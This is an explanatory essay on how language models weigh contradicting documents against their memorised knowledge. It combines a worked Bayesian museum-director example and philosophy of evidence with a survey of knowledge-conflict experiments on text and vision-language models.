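Suppose the source in the museum example is still 80 percent likely to be reliable, but if it isn't, its owner is a manipulator who always names Reyes, whoever has the job. The page is then certain to name Reyes if he is the director and has a 20 percent chance of naming him if he isn't. It is therefore only 5 times as likely to name him if he is the director as if he isn't, down from 41 times. If the model's memory gives Lind a 95 percent chance of being the director, then after reading the page the probability is about 93 percent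 for Lind and 3 percent for Reyes.

Ten more copies from the same person leave Reyes's probability at 3 percent, because the manipulator would have posted them whether or not they were true. Independent sources still raise it, but slowly. If each had its own one-in-five chance of belonging to someone who promotes Reyes, it would take four of them to put him ahead of Lind.

| Case | Reyes | Lind | Response supported |
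|---|---|---|---|
| One page, memory worth 95% | 19% | 78% | Rejection, with the page mentioned |
| One page, memory worth 82% | 46% | 46% | Professed uncertainty |
| One page, memory worth 60% | 66% | 22% | Theory change, with the doubt mentioned |
| Two independent pages, memory worth 95% | 90% | 9% | Theory change |
| One page or many copies, possible manipulator, memory worth 95% | 3% | 93% | Rejection |

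A model has to estimate all of these inputs from the date, the kind of site and its knowledge of how often such jobs change hands. The difference between 19 percent and 3 percent comes entirely from a guess about how the source goes wrong, which is a good reason for a model to explain its guess to the user.

### Hume on miracles

David Hume made much the same comparison in 1748, without the arithmetic. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, he weighs how strange a reported miracle would be against how strange it would be for the testimony to be false, and decides to "always reject the greater miracle." In the first museum case, the probability of a true report is 0.46 percent and that of a false one is 1.99 percent. The true report is less likely, which makes it the greater miracle, so Hume would keep Lind.

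Hume went further and held that uniform experience amounts to a proof against a miracle, and that no human testimony can establish one as the foundation of a religion. In *Hume's Abject Failure*, the philosopher of science John Earman argues that this turns sensible caution into dogmatism. If past experience reduces the probability of an exception to exactly zero, no testimony can raise it, because zero times anything is zero.

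Hume's critics challenged him with the story of an Indian prince who had never seen ice and refused to believe that water could turn solid. Hume answered that the prince reasoned correctly at first and needed only very strong testimony to change his mind. He wrote that frost did not contradict the prince's experience, because that experience came from warm climates. People in Sumatra, for example, have never seen water in Moscow in winter, so their experience leaves open whether it freezes there.

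This is a good defense of the prince, and it fits a language model even better. A model's training data contains nothing from after its cutoff, so a new director appointed since then does not conflict with anything in that data. But Earman replies that the defense proves too much for Hume's purposes, since every generalization extends beyond the cases someone has observed. He adds that the prince had probably seen molten metal harden as it cooled, and could have given ice some small probability by analogy. A model's training data includes many museums that changed directors, so the model should not assign zero probability to Reyes being the new director.

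Hume's contemporary Richard Price raised another objection. We believe a newspaper when it prints a winning lottery number, even though the odds against that number were enormous. Suppose a witness who is wrong one time in ten announces that ticket 79 has won. If the witness is equally likely to name any of the losing tickets by mistake, the announcement is 90 percent likely to be true, however many tickets there are. Adding tickets lowers the chance that 79 wins, but it lowers the chance that the witness names 79 by mistake by the same proportion.

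Pierre-Simon Laplace showed two cases where this stops working. The announcement may deserve much less belief if the witness has "some interest in choosing 79," such as a bet on it. Even an honest witness's report can be unreliable if every mistake produces the same report. If an urn holds one white ball and 999 black ones, and a witness misperceives the color one time in ten, a report of "white" is right only once in 112 cases, because so many black balls can be mistaken for a white one.

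The museum example shows both patterns. If the page guesses at random, raising the number of candidates from ten to a hundred lowers Reyes's probability only slightly, from 19 percent to 17. If someone may be manipulating the page, the same change lowers it from 3 percent to 0.25 percent. An unlikely claim therefore needs more support mainly when a mistaken source would be likely to make that particular claim.

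In 1838, Charles Babbage gave the best answer to Hume's stronger thesis when he argued that enough independent witnesses can overcome any improbability short of impossibility. Earman shows that each witness only has to be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't, by a margin that doesn't shrink toward zero as witnesses are added. This condition is surprisingly weak, because witnesses can meet it without being right most of the time.

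Even so, Earman does not believe the many people who say aliens abducted them. Their drawings of the aliens look alike, but he takes this as evidence that they watched the same television programs. In this form, Hume's practical advice still holds, though his claim to have a proof does not. The dispute over what Hume meant continues, and Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, calls Earman's attack "abusive and merciless." The museum example requires only that a model count independent origins rather than pages.

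### Explaining the page away

In the calculation so far, a model can keep its belief that Lind is the director only by doubting the page. The calculation assumes that the museum has a single director, that the page is about this museum, and that "director" means the person in charge. Exclusion, reinterpretation and peripheral change each involve giving up an assumption like these. In abeyance, the model supposes that one of them must be wrong but doesn't settle which.

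The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a theory in isolation, because scientists also rely on assumptions about their instruments and much else. Philosophers call these assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, scientists know that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. W. V. Quine extended this argument to all beliefs about the world, and philosophers now call this the Duhem-Quine problem.

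*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) uses two planets to illustrate that defending a theory with an extra assumption can turn out to be right or wrong. Astronomers in the early nineteenth century could not reconcile the orbit of Uranus with Newton's theory of gravity. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams calculated that an unknown planet would explain the irregularities, and a year later observers found Neptune. Le Verrier then tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit other astronomers had set aside as unexplained. He proposed a planet called Vulcan, and several people reported seeing it, but it did not exist. Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

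So we need some way of dividing the blame. Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let *h* be the core belief, *a* the auxiliary hypothesis, and *d* an observation that rules out their both being true. Then:

P(*h* given *d*) = P(*h*) × [1 − P(*a* given *h*)] / [1 − P(*a* given *h*) × P(*h*)]

In the museum example, let *h* be "Lind is the director," at 95 percent, and *a* be "the page names the right person," at 82 percent. Confidence in *h* falls to 77 percent, nearly the same as in the full calculation, while confidence in *a*, the weaker assumption, falls to 19 percent. Gershman emphasizes that people who hold on to a well-supported belief in this way need not be biased or stubborn, because doing so follows from the laws of probability.

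Reinterpretation works the same way, except that it explains the conflict by the meaning of a word. Suppose that at one museum in a hundred, pages give the title of director to a manager who works under the real head, and that at the Nordhavn Museum this manager is equally likely to be any of the nine people other than Lind. After one page calls Reyes the director, the probability that Reyes is such a manager under Lind is only about 3 percent, while the probability that Lind is the director and the page is simply mistaken is 74 percent. After a second, independent page, these probabilities are 15 percent and 8 percent. Reinterpretation is now more likely than rejection because two mistaken pages are unlikely to contain the same wrong name but could easily misuse the same title. But by then the probability that Reyes is the real director is 77 percent, so neither explanation justifies still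 believing that Lind is.

Reinterpretation is reasonable here because the assumption behind it already had some probability before the model saw the page, and the page was evidence for it. It would be less reasonable if the page had a staff list with Reyes at the top and Lind missing, and the model also assumed that the list was arranged by office number. If two unrelated assumptions each have a 1 in 100 chance of being true, the chance that both are true is only 1 in 10,000.

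The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a test that doesn't need exact numbers. He thought that every scientific theory has a hard core, which its supporters shield with a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses. Changing the belt is legitimate if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true. The Neptune hypothesis passed because astronomers could look for the planet with a telescope, and they found it. The idea that Reyes works under Lind also implies something testable, that the museum's staff page will still list Lind as in charge. If the model checks the page and finds that it doesn't, another excuse would only protect the model's original belief.

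Gershman's account also shows how contradicting evidence can be explained away indefinitely. Strevens's formula assumes that if the original auxiliary hypothesis is false, some other one will explain the observation perfectly. Gershman thinks people's intuitive theories tend to meet this condition. In one experiment he cites, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any page, so its ability to think of one is no evidence that the explanation is true. The model should instead consider how probable the explanation would have seemed before it read the page.

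### If the answer is known, why look at the page?

Saul Kripke presented a paradox in 1972 that seems to justify ignoring contrary evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives Gilbert Harman's report of the argument. Suppose someone knows that Lind directs the museum. Any evidence that she doesn't is then evidence against a truth, so it's misleading. People should disregard evidence they know to be misleading. Therefore, anyone who knows something may disregard all future evidence against it.

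Each step seems reasonable, but the conclusion is absurd. Harman's reply, which most philosophers accepted, is that new evidence can destroy the knowledge on which the argument depends. Before reading any pages, the model may be entitled to assume that a page naming someone else would be misleading. After two independent pages name someone else, the probability that Lind is the director is 9 percent. That is too low to count as knowledge, so the model has lost its reason for treating the pages as misleading.

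Kripke answered that a quick-thinking dogmatist can avoid the evidence before it weakens their belief. Similarly, a model with a search tool could decide not to search, on the grounds that any result that disagreed with it would be misleading. The statistician I. J. Good had already given the best response in 1967, when he proved that a rational person never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence. Someone who looks can always keep their original answer, and will sometimes find a reason to choose a better one.

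Harman's reply doesn't address a weaker kind of dogmatism, in which a person may be tempted to discard evidence because it is too weak to destroy knowledge. In the museum example, one page raises the probability of Reyes only to 19 percent. Lind is still well ahead, so a model might dismiss the page and stop counting it. Reyes would then be back at 0.56 percent when the second page arrives, and would again rise only to 19. A model that resets like this after every page could dismiss a hundred independent pages one at a time. Rejecting a page is therefore compatible with good reasoning only if the model keeps counting it as evidence.

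Rachel Fraser adds the case of Robert Millikan, whom Ehrenhaft accused of discarding measurements that didn't suit him. Millikan left out oil drops that were far from the value he considered plausible, which made his result more precise. When Gerald Holton read the notebooks in 1978, he was shocked by how much contrary data Millikan had not reported. Fraser sees a vicious circle, since Millikan was using his conclusion to choose the evidence for it. A defender can compare him to someone who completes a jigsaw puzzle and reasonably puts aside stray pieces from another box. But the person doing the puzzle can see that the picture is complete, whereas leaving out the pages that contradict a model's belief prevents it from checking how well the other pages fit with them.

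### Defying the data openly

In the essay *I defy the data*, Yudkowsky asks scientists to reject results openly. His example is a study of in-vitro fertilization in which 50 percent of the women whom strangers had secretly prayed for became pregnant, compared with 25 percent of the others. Yudkowsky announced that he defied the data, without accusing anyone of fraud or looking for a flaw in the method. He later heard that there had been a retraction and that the study was probably fraudulent.

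Open defiance rejects a result with unusually little explanation. It is better than a hasty reinterpretation in that it concedes that the theory and the result can't both be right. If someone repeats the experiment and gets the same result, the defiant person can't avoid the conflict. Yudkowsky allows defiance only against a single experiment. After several, one has to give up the theory or find something specifically wrong with the evidence. This matches the arithmetic for the museum, where the model can reasonably keep its belief after one contradicting page but should change it after two.

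One counterexample to this limit is a theory of the weak nuclear force that Murray Gell-Mann and a few colleagues published in 1957. It disagreed with seven experiments, all of which turned out to be wrong. People retell this story because the theorists were right, and we rarely hear about theorists who defied as much evidence and were wrong. Still, it shows that the number of contrary results isn't decisive if the theory is strong enough or the experiments share a weakness.

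A more serious problem is that a language model has no reputation to lose by defying the data. It can do so thousands of times a day without any feedback on whether it was right. It can partly make up for this by stating what evidence would change its answer. For example, "I think this page is mistaken, but I would accept Reyes if the museum's own website named him" commits the model to a condition for changing its answer, at least for the rest of the conversation.

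### Stakes, and the option of checking

The best action depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on the probabilities. In the case with the old memory, Reyes is 66 percent likely and Lind 22 percent. If a user wants a name for a photo caption, Reyes is the better choice. If the user is about to send the director confidential documents, wrongly choosing Reyes might hand them to an impostor, while wrongly choosing Lind might only delay them. Lind is the safer choice if the first mistake is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as the second. The model should still report that Reyes is probably the director, because the potential harm doesn't change how likely that is.

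Looking for another source is often better than choosing between the names. In the first museum case, a model that answers "Lind" after one page has a 22 percent chance of being wrong. If it first consults one more independent, equally reliable source, and changes its answer to Reyes only if that source also names him, the chance of error falls to below 9 percent. The search is worthwhile if its drawbacks are less than about 14 percent as bad as a mistake. For most questions about a museum director, a search takes a few seconds.

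Good's proof applies only when gathering the evidence takes no time or other resources. A model can't verify every fact in a long document, so it has to leave most of them unchecked. A fact deserves a search when the sources disagree about it and the user's decision depends on it.

More evidence does not always resolve a contradiction. In *Persistent Evidential Discordance*, Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024) distinguish three reasons why studies contradict each other: slips, such as a mistyped number; random noise, which averages out over many measurements; and systematic bias, which recurs when the same kind of study is repeated. Suspending judgment until more data come in is sound when the cause is a slip or noise, but if the cause is bias, the contradiction might never be resolved that way.

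They illustrate this with the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that vibrations in a large aluminum bar had revealed gravitational waves. Other laboratories built detectors, and many found nothing. Nobody could tell whose detector worked, because the only sure test was whether it gave the right result, and physicists disagreed about what that was. This is another form of the museum's problem of trust and belief. Most physicists had given up on Weber's result by 1975, but nobody knew whether such waves could be detected until 2015, when a new kind of instrument found them.

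Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros recommend looking at metadata, meaning information about how someone produced and processed the data. For the museum page, this means finding out who wrote it, when, and where the author got the name. Five directory sites that all copied from one database count as one source. A dated announcement from the museum's board would be stronger evidence than all five. A model without a search tool can't fetch the announcement, but it can tell the user to look for it.

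## How often do models follow the prompt instead of their memory?

Bayes' rule shows how a model should treat the page about Tomas Reyes. To find out what models actually do, researchers have mostly run versions of one experiment. Applied to the museum, it has four steps:

1. Ask the model who directs the Nordhavn Museum, without giving it a document. Its reply, "Mara Lind," is the closed-book answer.
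2. Drop the question if the model doesn't know the answer or keeps changing it.
3. Write a document that supports another answer, such as "Tomas Reyes."
4. Give the model the document along with the question, and count which answer it gives.

Researchers repeat this for hundreds or thousands of questions. Many then report the memorization ratio, which is the number of answers from memory divided by the total number from memory and the document. The ratio excludes all other answers. If a model answers from memory 30 times, from the document 60 times and in some other way 10 times, its ratio is 30/90, or 33 percent.

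### Swapped names and newly written passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used entity substitution, replacing every mention of the answer in a real passage with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. They trained T5, an early language model, to answer questions from passages, and wanted it to follow the altered ones. A version trained on general questions rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time, and gave the original answer up to 20 percent of the time. A version trained on questions about news articles gave the original answer up to 75 percent of the time.

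Much of what the models recalled came from the extra training. The version trained on general questions had a memorization ratio of about 30 percent on its own training questions, but only 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers had not come up in training. Adding swapped passages to the training lowered the 30 percent ratio to under 3 percent. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that the ratio also fell as models received more passages, all with the swapped name.

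Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapped names made the passages too easy to dismiss. For example, a passage saying that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument looks like a mistake. They asked eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to answer questions and write a paragraph of background supporting each answer. If a model named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, they had ChatGPT write a passage from scratch that gave the job to Jeff Dean. They used another model to check that each passage supported its answer, and dropped any question where a model changed its answer after reading its own background paragraph. The models then chose between the old answer, the new one and "uncertain."

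With swapped names, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2 in particular stuck to their old answers. With the newly written passages, the models mostly switched. On questions about named people, places and works, ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 3.7 percent and GPT-4's was 8.9 percent when two such passages contradicted the old answer and none supported it.

The same models saw both kinds of passage, which is good evidence that how a passage is written matters. However, the new passages were also stronger evidence. One claims that a town called Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the French government's official website. Rewriting removed the clues that pointed to the old answer and added reasons for the new one, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Longpre and colleagues had also tested smaller models on questions those models had trained on, which probably explains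 some of the disagreement.

Xie and colleagues then gave the models passages supporting both answers. With one passage for each answer, the memorization ratio rose to 43 percent for ChatGPT and 65 percent for GPT-4. In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su, Zhang and colleagues later found the same pattern in twelve models, with ratios below 50 percent when the models received only the contradicting passage and above 50 percent when they also received a supporting one.

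Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but that seems too harsh when there is one passage on each side. If two independent and equally reliable sources disagree, they roughly cancel out, and a model with a good memory should go with its memory. The effect of the order of the passages is harder to defend. The ratio for Llama2-7B, a small model from Meta, was 33 percent when the supporting passage came first and 83 percent when it came second.

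### How wrong the document is, and how sure the model is

Most of these experiments can't show whether models should generally follow documents, because a model that always ignored them would do well whenever they were false. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, each with a document that was either correct or altered.

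Their results give two rates for each model. The *correction rate* is the share of cases in which a true document replaces a false answer from memory, and the *corruption rate* is the share in which a false document replaces a true answer. GPT-4o and Claude Opus (an earlier model than Claude Opus 5) both had correction rates of about 90 percent, but the corruption rate was 61 percent for GPT-4o and 31 percent for Claude Opus. A model can therefore reject many more false documents without rejecting more true ones, as Claude Opus did.

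Wu and colleagues also varied how wrong the documents were. They multiplied doses by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed a name like Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. The further the document's answer was from the model's own, the less often the model accepted it. This is sensible, but it means a model is more likely to accept a slightly wrong dose than an absurd one.

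Wu and colleagues also found that models were less likely to accept a document when they were more confident in their closed-book answer, as measured by the probability they gave to its words. When this probability was 10 percentage points higher, the model was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to accept the document, depending on the subject. As a simple correction, the researchers kept the answer given without the document whenever the model was more confident in it than in the answer given with the document. This raised accuracy for all three models they tried it on, though the models then kept their own wrong answers somewhat more often.

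### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

Counting answers misses smaller changes. If a page raises the probability that a model answers "Reyes" from 1 percent to 40 percent, the model will usually still answer "Lind." Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores based on the probabilities themselves. For a question, let *c* be a context and *a* a possible answer. The persuasion score of the context is:

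persuasion(*c*) = sum over all answers of P(*a* given *c*) × log [P(*a* given *c*) / P(*a*)]

P(*a*) is the probability of the answer averaged over all the contexts under consideration. The score is zero if the context makes no difference to the answers. The susceptibility score belongs to the question, and is the average persuasion score of the contexts, weighted by how common they are:

susceptibility = sum over all contexts of P(*c*) × persuasion(*c*)

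Suppose half the pages about the museum name Reyes and half name Lind, and the model gives the name on the page 90 percent of the time and the other name 10 percent of the time. Averaged over all the pages, each name has a probability of 50 percent. Each page has a persuasion score of 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), which is 0.37 with natural logarithms, so the susceptibility is also 0.37. A model that always repeated the name on the page would score 0.69, and one that answered "Lind" 90 percent of the time regardless of the page would score 0.

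Du and colleagues computed these scores for Pythia, a family of small open models, on 122 kinds of question. Contexts that mentioned the subject of the question were more persuasive than those that didn't, and adding a word like "definitely" made contexts more persuasive mainly on yes-or-no questions. In 73 of the 122 kinds, models answering open questions were significantly less susceptible when asked about real people and places than when asked about invented ones.

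The persuasion score measures how much the answers change but not in which direction. A page about Reyes that made the model answer with a third name could score as high as one that made it answer "Reyes." *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by setting a target, such as always answering "Reyes," and measuring how far the context moves the model's answers toward it.

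### The task changes the result

Nearly all of these experiments asked the model to answer a question, often from the document. Sun and colleagues found that conflicts hardly affect copying but do affect answering from a passage. They also tried tasks where the model should not rely on the passage alone.

In one task, researchers told GPT-5.2 to use only its own knowledge, so the passage was a distraction. The model gave its learned answer 89 percent of the time when the passage agreed with it, 34 percent when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 72 percent when the contradiction was absurd. When the model had to answer from the passage alone, absurd contradictions lowered its score. Reluctance to accept absurd text would hurt a model on the passage task but help it on the knowledge task, so neither score alone shows whether a model handles conflicts well.

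The 34 percent is surprisingly low. The plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so the model may sometimes have had good reason to change its answer. But its instructions were not to use the passage.

In another task, models received a passage supporting each of two answers and were supposed to report both. Sun and colleagues then tried to strengthen the contradicting passage, either by adding an explanation of why the two passages disagreed or by repeating the passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation. Originally, an average of 23 percent of the models' errors were responses that gave only the contradicting answer. That share stayed at 23 percent with the explanation but rose to 48 percent with repetition. Repetition should have had no effect, because repeating a passage doesn't add another source.

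These conflicts can also distort experiments, since researchers increasingly use language models to grade answers. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to grade answers to a question about treating a toothache at home. The passage recommended motor oil, and the reference answer was "yes." One response agreed that home treatment works and repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. The sample is small, but a grader that marks down answers for following a false passage would make models appear to follow the prompt less often than they do.

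### Three regimes of conflict

Jeripity Venkata argues that studies seem to contradict each other because they mix three situations, or "regimes". When a model sees one document and nothing brings up its own answer, the quality of the document matters most. When its own answer competes with the document, which one it follows depends mainly on how well it knows the fact. When the instructions name the source to use, those instructions matter most.

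He tested this on five models with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each document was a single sentence naming the wrong person or thing. First he gave the models the sentence along with the question. Then he let each model answer the question, told it that a new source disagreed, and asked again. The last column gives each model's result from his smaller test, where he told it to use its own knowledge.

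| Model | Sentence alone | After the model had answered | Same, obscure subjects | Same, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

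The percentages show how often each model gave the answer in the false sentence. In the first column, where models saw only a bare sentence with no argument or source, four of the five followed it at least 96 percent of the time. This helps answer the question that Xie and colleagues left open. It suggests that models had resisted swapped names mainly because the rest of the passage still supported the old answer.

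The fall from the first column to the second is harder to interpret. Jeripity Venkata also put the model's earlier answer and the false sentence in a single message, and GPT-5.5 still followed the sentence 98 percent of the time. He concludes that a model defends an answer more when it has actually given that answer earlier in the conversation. However, only the longer conversation included the words "New source disagrees," which may have made the models more careful.

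These figures are also not corruption rates, because Jeripity Venkata kept questions that the models got wrong. Without a document, the models answered only 40 to 62 percent correctly. A model is more likely to follow a false sentence when it has no firm belief about the answer. In the single-message version, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence 83 percent of the time when its own answer had been wrong, and 57 percent when it had been right.

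In the last column, GPT-5.5 was told to use its own knowledge and followed the false sentence only 6 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-5.2 gave its learned answer in only 34 percent of cases with a plausible passage. GPT-5.5 is a newer model, it was warned that the document might contain errors, and it saw an arbitrary wrong name instead of a passage from a real source. All five models in the table are older than Claude Opus 5, and they differ too much from one another to show how a later model would behave.

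### Famous facts, changing facts and larger models

In the table, every model followed the false sentence less often for famous subjects than for obscure ones, though the difference was very small for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jeripity Venkata measured fame by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Fouilhé and colleagues used false statements about capitals to test whether models relied more on memory for countries whose names appear more often in ordinary text. They found this effect in only 17 of their 31 models, and it disappeared in Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested. They suggest that models trained on much more text may learn even rare facts well enough that frequency no longer makes a difference. Their frequency measure may also be a poor match for the models' training text.

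Augenstein reports that in her group's experiments, altered documents shifted models' answers more for facts that never change than for facts that do. Whether a fact can change predicted the size of the shift better than its popularity did. A model should instead accept a new museum director more readily than a new founding date, because only the director can change. If the pattern holds generally, models most resist the prompt on facts where their memory is most likely to be out of date.

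Part of the result may come from how her group measured persuasion, which builds on the score from Du and colleagues. If a model has learned several answers to a question because the answer keeps changing, it may already give the new answer some probability. The document then changes that probability less, so it scores lower even if the model ends up accepting it.

Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect using the number of edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, an online database of facts. Fame predicted resistance, but the number of edits did not. However, his questions were mostly about things that don't change, like who directed a film, and he counted edits to the whole entry rather than to the fact in question. We can therefore infer little about museum directors from his result.

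Larger models usually rely more on memory, but not in every version of the experiment. Longpre and colleagues found that as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, its memorization ratio rose from under 15 percent to at least 50 percent on questions like those in its training. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same tendency across their 31 models. The likely reason is that larger models know more. But when Su and colleagues gave models one passage supporting their memory and one contradicting it, the larger models in each family relied less on memory. The ratio fell from 77 percent in the smallest Qwen1.5 model to 60 percent in the largest.

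The later stages of training don't consistently raise or lower a model's reliance on memory. In experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, these stages reduced it by an average of 13 percentage points in Qwen3 models and increased it by 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

### How the belief is worded

People rarely write "The capital of France is London" as a plain statement. They may say that they heard it somewhere, ask whether it's true or tell the model to remember it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, phrased 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and tested them on 18 open models. They analyzed the 16 that had learned enough of the facts. After each claim they asked two questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. A model counted as following the claim only if it answered no to the first and yes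 to the second. Their context-following rate is the share of answer pairs that followed the claim, out of those that followed either the claim or memory. It equals 100 percent minus the memorization ratio.

The most persuasive wordings included commands ("Remember that..."), formal language, appeals to authority, and talking to the model as if it were a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"). The least persuasive included questions, claims with "might," and reports of somebody else's belief ("My brother believes...").

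Some of this is reasonable, since a reference book is usually a better source than somebody's brother, and "might" signals doubt. But a childish tone isn't evidence of whether a claim is true. Another persuasive wording was "Suppose London is the capital of France", and a model that goes along with it may only be accepting the user's hypothesis for the sake of argument.

The wording of the question also matters, sometimes more than anything about the model. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement the same and changed only the question after it. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of answers that came from memory by 95 percentage points. Unrelated text can have a large effect too. In one Pythia model, inserting about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised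 the share of answers that followed the statement from 29 to 93 percent. In some newer models, the same text lowered that share by up to 39 points.

A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence about a model in general. All 31 models were more likely to follow a false claim when a fluent passage elaborated on it than when a single sentence stated it, but few other effects held in every model.

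Artificial tests may also exaggerate how much models resist contradictory evidence, because models were less likely to reject the real documents that Augenstein's group collected. Documents from fact-checking sites and documents published after the claim had more influence, while references to outside sources made little difference.

### What the two-way count hides

If a model answers "Lind" after reading the page about Reyes, the experiment records that it kept its answer. But the model may have ignored, rejected, excluded or reinterpreted the page, been unsure about it, or held it in abeyance. The experiment records all six of these responses to anomalous data, out of eight, in the same way. How it records a seventh, peripheral change, depends on the scoring rule, because a model that replies that Lind and Reyes are co-directors has given both names.

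Researchers often can't tell the difference afterwards because the experiments restrict how models can answer. Xie and colleagues had the models pick from a list; Du, Kümpel and colleagues accepted only yes or no; and Fouilhé and colleagues limited answers to ten tokens. These formats make it practical to score thousands of answers, but they leave no room for a model to explain why a page might be unreliable.

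Answers that follow the document are just as mixed. Su and colleagues tested three kinds of contradicting passage. For the actress Anne Hathaway, the misinformation passage said she had won a Hugo Award, a prize for science fiction. Another passage dated the award to 2033, and the third was about a novelist with the same name. When Llama2-70B read only a contradicting passage, it gave its original answer 9.5 percent of the time for misinformation, 7.8 percent for future dates and 3.7 percent for shared names. Su and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to the less obvious conflicts. But a model that answers "Hugo Award" after reading about the novelist hasn't given up a belief about the actress. Its answer is counted as a switch even though it may have kept the passage separate from what it knows about her.

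The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the prompt nor the model's memory. In Jeripity Venkata's longer conversations, DeepSeek V3 gave such answers 25.5 percent of the time. It followed the false sentence in 53 percent of all cases, or 72 percent when those answers are excluded. He describes them as hedging or refusal, so some of them may be expressions of uncertainty, which the museum calculations supported when the page and the model's memory were equally reliable. Others are mistakes. When Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such answers to passages with swapped names, they found that the model had made up almost half. One passage stated that "El Pollo Loco," Spanish for "the crazy chicken," means "Chile," and the model answered "the oiled bird."

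## Do models overlook evidence that contradicts them?

A model that answers "Mara Lind" after receiving the page about Tomas Reyes may simply have overlooked the page. Unlike the students in Chinn and Brewer's first experiment, models usually don't have to comment on every piece of evidence, and the page can fail to affect the answer in three ways:

- The model doesn't register the evidence, so its processing is much the same as if the page had named Lind.
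- The model registers the evidence but doesn't mention it. It may report lower confidence, for example, while its reply is just "Lind."
- The model mentions that the page names Reyes and then answers "Lind" anyway, without giving a reason.

When a model mentions evidence and then disregards it, the effect on the answer is the same as if it had ignored the evidence, though this isn't ignoring in the strict sense, and it isn't rejection unless the model gives a reason. A user reading the reply can catch the problem only if the model mentions the evidence.

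### Pictures with one detail changed

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, notice changes to familiar things. The study altered one detail in each picture, producing chickens with three legs and Adidas logos with four stripes, and asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs or stripes. All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17 percent accuracy, and 76 percent of their answers would have been correct for the normal object. When an animal had an extra leg, they counted correctly only 2 percent of the time.

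These models could have failed to detect the extra leg, or detected it and answered from memory. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for the rest of the model. The classifier recovered the number of legs 95 percent of the time, so the encoders' output contained information about the extra leg. This result is only indirect evidence about the five models in the main test, because outsiders can't inspect their encoders. It also doesn't show that the count reached the part of the model that writes the answer.

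People also found some of the pictures hard, scoring between about 45 and 96 percent under a time limit. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an easier test, with 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures and mostly small numbers to count. People got 97.5 percent of the altered pictures right. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6 percent on the normal pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones. In 77 percent of their errors, the models gave the normal number, far more often than ordinary miscounting would explain. The improvement from 17 percent to 49.5 percent may be due more to the easier pictures than to the newer models.

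Models were worse at noticing a missing part than an extra one. They gave the normal number for 64 to 67 percent of pictures where the researchers had removed a part, such as a dog's fourth leg, and for 22 to 36 percent of pictures where the researchers had added one. A model that recognizes a dog and recalls how many legs dogs have would make this kind of mistake.

Alzahrani and colleagues found some evidence that models register the altered part but make too little use of it. In two models where they measured attention, the models paid 35 and 20 percent more attention to the altered parts when they answered correctly than when they answered incorrectly. Increasing this attention raised accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points on average, even with the best settings for each model. Telling models that some pictures were altered and that they should count only what they saw raised accuracy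 by 4.3 points.

The researchers switched off the models' written reasoning for the main test, so people who use these models with reasoning may see better results. But switching it on in four open models improved results by only 3.8 points. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40 percent as reasoning got longer, then fell. On 36 percent of the questions, o3 didn't reason at all, perhaps because the pictures looked familiar.

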